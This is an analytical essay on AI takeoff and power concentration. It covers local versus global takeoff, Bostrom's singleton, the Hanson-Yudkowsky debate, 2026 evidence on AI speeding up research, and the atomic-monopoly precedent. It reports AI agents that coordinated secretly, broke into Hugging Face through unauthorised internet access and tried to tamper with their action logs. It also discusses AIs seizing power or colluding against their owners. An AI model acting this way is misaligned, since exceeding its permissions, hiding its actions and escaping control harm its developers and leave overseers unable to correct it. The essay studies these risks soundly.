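# Local takeoff and unipolar outcome: two separate questions about AI power

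## Where capability grows and who ends up in control

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which AI sharply speeds up economic growth. Writers on the subject ask two questions about it. One is whether capability grows in a single project that leaves everyone else behind or in many projects at once. The other is whether power ends up with one actor or with several that can check one another. The answers may often go together, with a runaway project ending up in control of the world or shared progress leading to shared power. But they can also differ, because a project can lose its lead if its work is stolen, and evenly matched states can agree to a common government.

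Most definitions of takeoff concern its speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which established much of the vocabulary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. A moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead. Under his 2018 definition, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises, a takeoff is slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Both definitions leave open where the growth happens.

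### Local and global takeoff

In a local takeoff, one project's capability grows far faster than everyone else's. In a global takeoff, which some writers call distributed, many projects advance together and none is far ahead.

The mechanism usually proposed for a local takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separated the loop into parts that run at different speeds. AI can improve software, where the main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, about three months. It can design better chips, which takes many months to have an effect because factories must adopt the designs and produce new stock. And AI-controlled robots can build more chip factories, which takes years.

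How local the growth is depends on whether the explosion in AI capability needs only better software, or also better chips or new factories. If software is enough, whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms can go ahead alone, and Davidson and colleagues thought that power could then concentrate in one country or even one company. They gave about even odds that the software loop could keep progress accelerating by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. If the explosion also needs better chips, the leader depends on firms in places like Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needs new factories, it would involve much of the world's industry, probably including China and the Gulf states.

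Publishing research also makes a takeoff more global. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front.

### Outcomes, and the advantage that may lead to one

A unipolar outcome is a lasting state of the world in which one actor, human or AI, holds decisive control. A multipolar outcome is a lasting state in which several actors can check one another. Bostrom's book used "multipolar" more loosely. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, says he meant any situation where no single agent takes over the world, which would include chaos.

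The idea of a *decisive strategic advantage* connects growth to outcome. Bostrom defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. More recent writers on strategy also require the advantage to be permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition in which the holder can get its way across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the reasoning behind this requirement, which is that past some point AI itself may help the leader hold or widen the gap permanently. A lead that would permit conquest this year but not next year therefore meets only Bostrom's definition.

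On either definition, the holder of the advantage could dominate the world but may choose not to. Patell and Guest base a strategy on this possibility, in which the United States would show its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. They do not think rivals would be easily convinced, because an aggressive government could make the same promises while it waited for its chance, and a sincere one could change its mind if new people took office or the power proved tempting.

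People who hold such an advantage may hesitate to use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's observation that people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. He argued that many of the factors that restrain humans would not apply to an artificial system. If he is right, an artificial system would be much more likely than a person to use its advantage.

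It is also far from clear that anyone can get such an advantage. A state that wanted to dominate nuclear powers would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and Patell and Guest note that this requires meeting many demanding technical conditions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates the size of the lead needed with an invented scale. If today's best AI is at level 1, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at 15. A takeoff could be entirely local and still not give the leader that large a lead.

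### Bostrom's singleton

"Singleton" is the oldest and broadest of these terms for concentrated control. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published in a journal in 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

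A singleton can take many forms under Bostrom's definition. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine, provided that nothing else is strong enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. He added two forms that have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced people or cultures come to hold the same basic values, and the values together with everyone who holds them count as the "agency". The other is a self-enforcing moral code, such as one that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted such a code and can tell who is complying, holdouts do better by joining, so the code spreads to everyone. If it is prescriptive enough to coordinate society as a whole, the result is a singleton.

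All of these singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. A singleton could still contain many independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

A machine that nobody can resist probably needs a local takeoff, and a dictatorship might, but several other forms of singleton do not. A world republic can come about by negotiation among equals, and shared values or a moral code can spread through a population in which nobody is ahead. Bostrom described a political route, in which support for a singleton builds as coordination problems get worse, or jumps after a catastrophe. His examples are the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both grew out of world wars. They are weak examples, since neither came close to being a singleton.

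Most singletons are unipolar outcomes, but a world that had converged on a moral code would be a borderline case, because it is a stretch to call a moral code an actor. Such a world would certainly not be a tyranny. Bostrom stressed in his 2017 paper that a singleton is compatible both with many people shaping the future together and with a narrow group capturing it, so one could consistently want a singleton and fear that a small group will capture the future. Some later usage is narrower. AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* defines an AI singleton as an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans, which excludes the republic and the moral code.

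### The four combinations

With two answers to each question there are four possible cases.

| | Unipolar outcome | Multipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Local takeoff | One lab's AI outgrows every rival and takes control of the world. | One lab pulls far ahead, and rival states steal its AI and catch up. |
| Global takeoff | Many states advance together, then create a world government by treaty. | Many labs and states advance together and go on checking one another. |

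A trained AI model can be stolen by copying its *model weights*, the learned numbers it consists of. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers cannot keep well-resourced thieves out, a huge lead is unlikely, because competitors can always catch up by stealing. However, a thief also needs the skill to use the model and keep improving it.

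Restraint by the leader is a less obvious way to get from a local takeoff to a multipolar outcome, and calling the result multipolar is awkward. If the leader keeps its overwhelming capacity but promises not to use it, its rivals survive only because the leader allows it, and they cannot really check its power. Patell and Guest distinguish such promises from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten its adversaries' survival. The world would become fully multipolar only if the leader took such an action or its lead faded.

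### How the two questions ran together

Some of the confusion comes from terminology. *AI takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this discussion, defines a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability. This definition combines speed and place, which leaves no term for progress that is very fast and widely shared. By 2020, people who discussed local and global takeoff were also using "unipolar", "multipolar" and "decisive strategic advantage" for much the same contrast. This overlap goes back at least to a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson over whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world.

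The researcher Issa Rice made a better attempt at separating the two questions in a wiki table, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*. One column covers discontinuity, which Rice defined as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined. This is a sudden local takeoff. Another column covers a decisive strategic advantage or unipolar outcome. The separation is incomplete because the second column treats the capacity and the result as one thing, and its heading also includes whether a single project can get massively ahead, which is again a question about growth.

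Rice compared five views, and in four of them the answers to the two questions match, though one of the four has a question mark. Rice lists Yudkowsky as a yes on both questions, and Christiano, Hanson and Eric Drexler, who expected AI to arrive as a collection of specialised services, as a no on both. The exception is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued that shared progress can still produce a dominant project. The matching answers in the best-known views help explain why people stopped treating the questions as separate.

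In a note on the table, Rice called an advantage without a discontinuity "a little weird", on the grounds that anyone who gained such an advantage without a large lead in AI could probably produce the discontinuity soon afterwards. Rice therefore suggested asking whether there is an advantage at all and, if so, whether a discontinuity caused it. This reasoning seems right but incomplete. A government that had subdued its rivals could surely outpace them in AI too, but then its control would cause its lead, which reverses the usual account. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a singleton that forms by treaty, where no project ever has an advantage over the others.

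### Whose control, and at what date

Two people who keep the terms apart can still put the same future in different cells of the table, because they count different things as an actor. Suppose five labs in one country stay about equally capable while every other country falls years behind. The takeoff is global if the actors are labs but local if they are states, and the country might go on to dominate the world without any lab dominating the country. The opposite can also happen, when one lab defeats its domestic competitors but its country has strong rivals abroad.

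Writers differ on what kind of actor could end up in control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, into hierarchy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) allow that almost all power could end up with a single country, company or person. The actor's size affects how plausible such an outcome is. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading group's discussion of *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) found it plausible that the United States, which was a large fraction of the world, could have dominated the rest with its first atomic bombs, but she thought a small group within the country would have struggled to do the same.

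Labs and states are also hard to separate in practice. In the United States, companies currently have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI, as Patell and Guest concede, but the government can buy what they make or form closer ties with them. Rivals may assume that a lab and its government already act as one. Chinese military researchers took the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power. Davidson and colleagues also mention the risk that the heads of the leading project could use its AI to stage a coup. Control would then pass from the state to a few individuals, with no change in who leads on capability.

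Having many AI systems under different owners can make a world look more multipolar than it is. Bostrom's 2017 paper points out that if a thousand AIs are all copies of one template, they may share the same flaw and could then fail in the same way.

The date at which one judges the outcome matters as much as the unit. A 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence*'s eleventh chapter describes two ways a world with several superintelligent systems could still become a singleton. A second technological leap could give one of them a decisive advantage, or they could unite by treaty. One participant in *Superintelligence 17* similarly said that a world of emulations (human minds copied into software) could begin highly multipolar but not stay so for long, because AI research would continue. In 2017, Bostrom doubted that a balance of power among AIs would last without a state strong enough to enforce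 the law on them.

Unipolar periods can end. Patell and Guest note that adversaries might expect an American advantage to be temporary, because they would catch up in AI or find strengths elsewhere. But Bostrom thought that a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge.

If a multipolar world can turn into a singleton but a singleton never breaks up, time favours the unipolar outcome whatever the takeoff looked like. For example, a multipolar world with a 1% chance each year of becoming a singleton has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and a 5% chance of surviving three. The 1% is purely illustrative, but any constant risk eventually makes a singleton almost certain. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which he considered more likely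 true than not. His main evidence was the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states to nation states and international bodies. Someone could accept all of this and still expect AI to arrive in many places at once, followed by centuries of rivalry. Bostrom also claimed only that a singleton might be permanent, not that it would be.

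## Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom: from one fast-growing project to one ruler

In the best-known account of AI and power, one project grows so fast that nobody else can keep up, and the project or its AI then rules the world. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this scenario in blog posts in late 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2014.

### The 2008 debate

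*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, which begin with UberTool, an imaginary company of Hanson's that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next. It goes to market only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

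The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw early that computer tools could help people make better computer tools, and he led a skilled team with that aim for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

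Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", by which he meant that one AI would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. He expected this mainly because an AI's work can produce a better AI. Engelbart's mouse helped his team but did not make them any cleverer, whereas an AI that improves its own design brings more intelligence to the next improvement. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission sets off slightly less than one more on average, but runs away if each sets off slightly more than one.

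This explains why growth might be fast, but Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting it to be local. The first AI to take over poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against later AIs. AIs with different designs would find it hard to share what they had learned. AI projects with different values would be less willing to cooperate than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

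Hanson also expected very fast growth. He thought machine intelligence might cause the whole economy to double in months or even weeks. He replied that one system's growth rate matters only relative to that of the rest of the world. An AI that doubles its abilities every month gains no advantage if everyone else's abilities double every month too. Hanson expected firms to trade with and copy one another enough for growth to be shared.

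He listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A competitor is more likely to dominate if past wins make future wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is less likely to dominate if firms need one another's products, share standards and leak information. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and suggested several more, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. So the two men had much the same theory of what makes growth local, but they disagreed about how the factors would turn out for AI.

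Hanson acknowledged that our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth. But the gains from farming and industry were much less unequal, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily than before. Yudkowsky thought the rise of human brains was the better precedent for AI.

The AI of the 2020s doesn't fit Yudkowsky's picture or Hanson's very well. The leading models need enormous computing power and huge amounts of human writing, which is closer to Hanson's accumulation of small contributions than to one brilliant design. But Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and general learning methods succeeded instead. The need for computing power makes a local takeoff in someone's basement very unlikely, but it also limits the serious contenders to a handful of rich organisations.

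### Bostrom's argument about speed and lag

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares how long a takeoff lasts with how far behind the nearest competitor is. In past races for strategically important technologies, the gap was typically between a few months and a few years. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible if the takeoff is of intermediate length.

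Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, each gain adds to the optimisation power. Growth then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

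If capability grows fast enough relative to the gap between two projects, an ordinary lead could become overwhelming without the leader doing anything better than its rival. Suppose two projects follow exactly the same path six months apart. The *clock-time lead*, which is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current position, is always six months. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 67 million times as capable, because six months contain 26 doublings. This example is only illustrative, since nobody can measure capability on a scale like this and growth could not continue at that rate for long.

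Bostrom also saw forces that work against the leader. For example, a follower can often copy ideas that the leader had to discover. If copying is easy, the gap between them will shrink before the takeoff begins, and even a fast takeoff might then include several projects.

Bostrom thought that a project that gained a decisive strategic advantage would probably go on to form a singleton (a world order with one top-level decision-maker). He expected human leaders to be more restrained than an AI by factors such as doubt about winning, disloyal subordinates and moral scruples. If an AI also had a goal that more resources would always help it achieve, leaving its rivals alone would mean giving up resources and might give them time to catch up. This argument is much stronger for such an AI than for a human government, which may care more about keeping what it has.

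### The inference in five steps

Set out in full, the route from a local takeoff to a single ruler has five steps:

1. One project's capability outgrows everyone else's.
2. Its lead becomes decisive before any rival catches up.
3. The lead stays exclusive, so nobody else obtains what the project has.
4. Whoever holds the advantage can use it and chooses to do so.
5. The holder can make its position permanent.

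A local takeoff by definition establishes only step 1. It makes step 2 more likely, but steps 3, 4 and 5 need their own support. Short versions of the argument tend to leave this out. The essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* similarly says that the claim that the United States must build powerful AI before China does rests on several unstated premises that need separate analysis. Even when each premise is quite plausible, the conclusion can still be doubtful. If step 1 is certain and each later step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of a permanent ruler is only about 41%.

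**Step 1** depends partly on whether AI research can speed itself up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for such a feedback loop in software. The main quantity is the returns to research effort, *r*, which compares the growth of an automated research workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates from historical data put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

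Chan and colleagues list limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and long training runs as possible obstacles. Computing power for experiments may be the most serious. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

A high *r* also makes growth fast without making it local. The feedback loop would speed up every project that had automated its research, so step 1 requires one project to automate well before the others or to have much more computing power. Kokotajlo (2019) summarises and then argues against the main objection, which is that no project is likely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and that coalitions will form to offset the leader's advantage. The first half is essentially Hanson's and is an objection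 to step 1. The second half is an objection to step 2, since a project could be well ahead of each rival but weaker than all of them together.

**Step 2** is the subject of a model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. They imagine that the first powerful AI prepares an attack on the second, which prepares a defence. The outcome is unipolar if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. For example, if the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the first AI is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15 units, the attack 30 and the defence 3, its chance is about 0.3%.

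The length of the takeoff drops out of this inequality because the model assumes that both takeoffs take equally long and that the second AI cannot start its defence until its own takeoff ends. This seems to contradict Bostrom, but speed matters again if governments can defend themselves with older technology or a half-developed AI, since a slow takeoff gives them longer to do so. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards expecting a unipolar outcome, partly because cyberwarfare seems to favour the attacker when both sides invest little. They add that the balance may shift to the defender as investment grows, because a defender who finds and repairs most of its weaknesses is hard to attack.

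Step 2 also fails if a huge lead in AI does not bring a huge lead in weapons, industry or anything else that matters in a conflict. According to Chan and colleagues, even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time and specialised materials need supply chains. But they think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. That example is sensible because a cyberattack needs few new factories.

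**Step 3** fails if rivals steal or copy the leader's AI, or find the same methods independently. A local takeoff may make theft more likely, because a bigger lead makes the leader's secrets more valuable. It could also give the leader better security, so the net effect is hard to predict. But exclusivity only has to last until the leader has used its advantage. If that takes a few weeks, a theft six months later makes no difference.

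**Step 4** covers both ability and will. Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate that one mind could be more powerful than any other without killing people or telling them what to do. In his view, whether it does so depends on its goals, which a fast rise to power does not determine. A human holder's own courts, employees or voters might stop it. It might also fail to realise how large its advantage was until rivals had caught up. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead might cause rivals to strike or make threats first. The leader might then never get to use its advantage.

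**Step 5** is perhaps the hardest for a human government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine" in which the winner of an AI race secures its position permanently by forcibly stopping every other AI programme. But it also notes that the winning state might not remain stable internally. A local takeoff helps with step 5 only while the leader keeps growing faster than its followers. If AI reached a physical or practical ceiling, followers would eventually catch up, and a leader that had not yet used its advantage would lose it.

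The first three steps can support one another. A faster takeoff makes an early lead larger and leaves less time for anyone to steal it. In Yudkowsky's version, the takeoff lasts weeks or hours, so steps 2 and 3 follow almost automatically. They are much more doubtful if a takeoff takes years.

### When the AI is in control

The AI itself may hold the advantage in steps 4 and 5, with its developer among the losers. Proponents of the dominance doctrine assume that the operators of a superintelligent AI will be able to control it. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, supporters of a rival "extinction doctrine" expect similar progress but think that humanity is not on track to develop the necessary methods of control. On their view, a country could build superintelligent AI first without becoming the ruler.

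Counting the powers in a world is harder if AIs can be independent actors. A company whose AI does what it is told is one power. If the AI pursues its own goals, the company and the AI are two powers, though only one may remain after a while. Five competing companies with disobedient AIs could therefore contain ten powers, or fewer than five if the AIs cooperated with one another against their owners.

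There is already some evidence that copies of an AI can cooperate without permission. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to roughly 1,200 of its AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI ran all of these agents on similar tasks, so the incident does not show that AIs from competing companies would cooperate. But it suggests that one should not count every copy as a separate power.

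When a rival state steals a model, the theft helps restore the balance between the two states if the model obeys whoever runs it. But if the model has aims of its own, both states may now be running copies of the same disobedient AI. The world would then look multipolar because it still had rival governments, even though one set of goals was gaining influence in both states.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count only superintelligent AIs when they call an outcome unipolar or multipolar. They expect that superintelligent AIs acting on their own to gain power would shape the future more or less exclusively. By this count, a world with one obedient superintelligence and many human governments is unipolar. They tentatively prefer a world with several superintelligences. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single ruler has a 10% chance of being friendly, whereas in a large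 population about 10% would be friendly and could speak up for humanity. They admit that people might become casualties of a war among the AIs. The calculation also works only if the AIs' values differ, which they may not if developers all use similar training methods.

### Was one project outgrowing the rest in late 2026?

The best evidence on step 1 comes from inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, an independent evaluator, sent a small team there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

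Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

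Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that for progress to double, researchers' work has to speed up roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She treats a model's capability as the product of better software and more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, which gives four to nine times. Her estimate is higher than that because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve times.

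If these estimates are right, the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described has started in a weak form, with people still in it. It may well get stronger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This also bears on step 3, because it suggests that Anthropic thinks some of its lead consists of knowledge that rivals could use.

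Hanson objected that growth has to be measured against everyone else's, but METR's main figure compares Anthropic with its own past. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. We can't tell from either explanation how fast the other developers were improving.

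Google DeepMind is the obvious comparison. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, Google reported using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas. These findings are compatible because AI can help a great deal with parts of a project without changing its overall pace much.

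Suppose the October report was right, and that Anthropic doubled its pace while Google, which had been moving at a similar pace, did not speed up. Each year Anthropic would then make what used to be two years' worth of progress, and its clock-time lead over Google would grow by a year. That would be a serious divergence, but far slower than anything Yudkowsky had in mind. If Google has since sped up too, the lead would grow more slowly or not at all.

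Scores for finished models show that a large developer can still catch up quickly. At the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on an index of AI ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash range, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. Google drew level with OpenAI even though it reported no significant speed-up from AI. This tie would be surprising if a single project had already left everyone else behind, though it does not show how far Anthropic was ahead of these two competitors.

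Public scores can also miss a lead inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that newer internal models raised an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. If developers use their best models for research long before releasing them, growth could become local while the products on sale still look evenly matched. On the public evidence, AI is speeding up research in at least one company, but no project is outgrowing the rest of the world. A better test of step 1 would be to repeat METR's study inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind and compare all three companies over the same months.

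## The American atomic monopoly of 1945–1949 and proposals to deter an AI monopoly

For just over four years from 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, a clearer lead than any AI developer had in late 2026. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the world still had no common government. This is probably the best precedent for a concentrated lead that does not turn into control of the world. It is also the background to a much-discussed 2025 proposal to stop any state from gaining such a lead in AI.

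### How the monopoly ended

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb, cost about $2 billion. Spending in its most expensive year was around 0.4% of national output. More than 80% of the money went on the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%. The first test took place on 16 July 1945.

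Soviet intelligence had sources inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team there, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed on some of the same information. Soviet scientists were working on a lighter and more powerful design, but Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project for Stalin, wanted to build the American one first because it had already worked. The Soviets tested their copy on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the American test.

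The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project one to two years. In 1951, a US congressional committee had estimated at least eighteen months. The saving was limited because stolen drawings did not supply any plutonium. A shortage of uranium also held the project back, and the about 100 tons that Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945 may have saved about a year by themselves. If these estimates are right, the American monopoly would have ended by about 1951 even without spies.

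American officials mostly expected the atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, though several of the project's scientists guessed about five. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month.

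### Why the monopoly did not become control

The American arsenal was tiny for most of the period. These are the official counts, which the US government declassified decades later:

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |

Some independent estimates of the 1949 American stockpile are higher, at around 235 bombs. Even the official numbers overstate what the United States could have done in the early years. It stored the bombs in pieces, and a team of about forty people needed roughly two days to assemble one. In 1948, only about thirty aircraft could carry them. The American advantage became large only near the end of the monopoly.

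Military planners doubted that even the larger arsenal would win a war. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. It did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. So the United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. It might have got one if the monopoly had lasted a few more years, since the stockpile passed 800 bombs in 1952.

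Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, although how willing he was to see the threat carried out is disputed. The Truman administration adopted neither idea. NSC 68, a policy paper of 1950, rejected a first strike on the grounds that it would probably not make the Soviet leadership give in and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

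Others, including Albert Einstein, wanted a world government. The United States came closest to offering one with the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and all nuclear work with military potential, and would send inspectors to every country. No state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed eliminating the bombs before setting up controls. A UN commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent and went no further.

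In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated preventive war and the Baruch Plan as two ways the United States could have tried to turn its atomic monopoly into a singleton. He thought the Baruch Plan, the peaceful option, might have had a chance. According to Bostrom, Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. Bostrom saw the episode as an example of human restraint that he did not expect from an AI.

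### How well the precedent fits AI

Some of this applies to AI. A rich and determined rival that knows a technology can be built is likely to build it, and the leader is likely to underestimate how soon. Espionage helps such a rival most when its main obstacle is a lack of knowledge.

A stolen AI model is worth much more than a stolen bomb design. The design Fuchs gave the Soviet Union was the least expensive part of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviets still had to build the reactors and plants and make each bomb. A trained model is a finished product that a thief can copy as often as it likes. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The nearest equivalent to uranium is computing power, and Delaney allows in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might have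 too few chips to keep up even if it had the same models.

A lead in AI might also compound in a way that a lead in atomic bombs did not, because AI could help design better AI. Additional bombs mattered less and less once both sides could destroy each other's cities. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a 49-month monopoly on AI might be far longer than its holder needed.

Another difference favours the follower. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack in 1945, but China and Russia have them now. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, therefore argues that nuclear deterrence is the most important element of the race. If advanced AI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, but if AI threatens to undermine it, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to strike back, whoever is ahead.

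Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power completely. Governments can keep their missile control systems off any outside network, and an attempt to disable the missiles physically might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. The political scientist James Fearon, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, also expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. If they are right, a country with a huge lead in AI could still be in something like Truman's position, able to do terrible damage but not to dictate terms.

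### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The Soviet Union could do little about the American bomb project except copy it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states behind in AI have another option, which is to sabotage the leader's project before it is finished. The paper calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Its strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and building up American chip production. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

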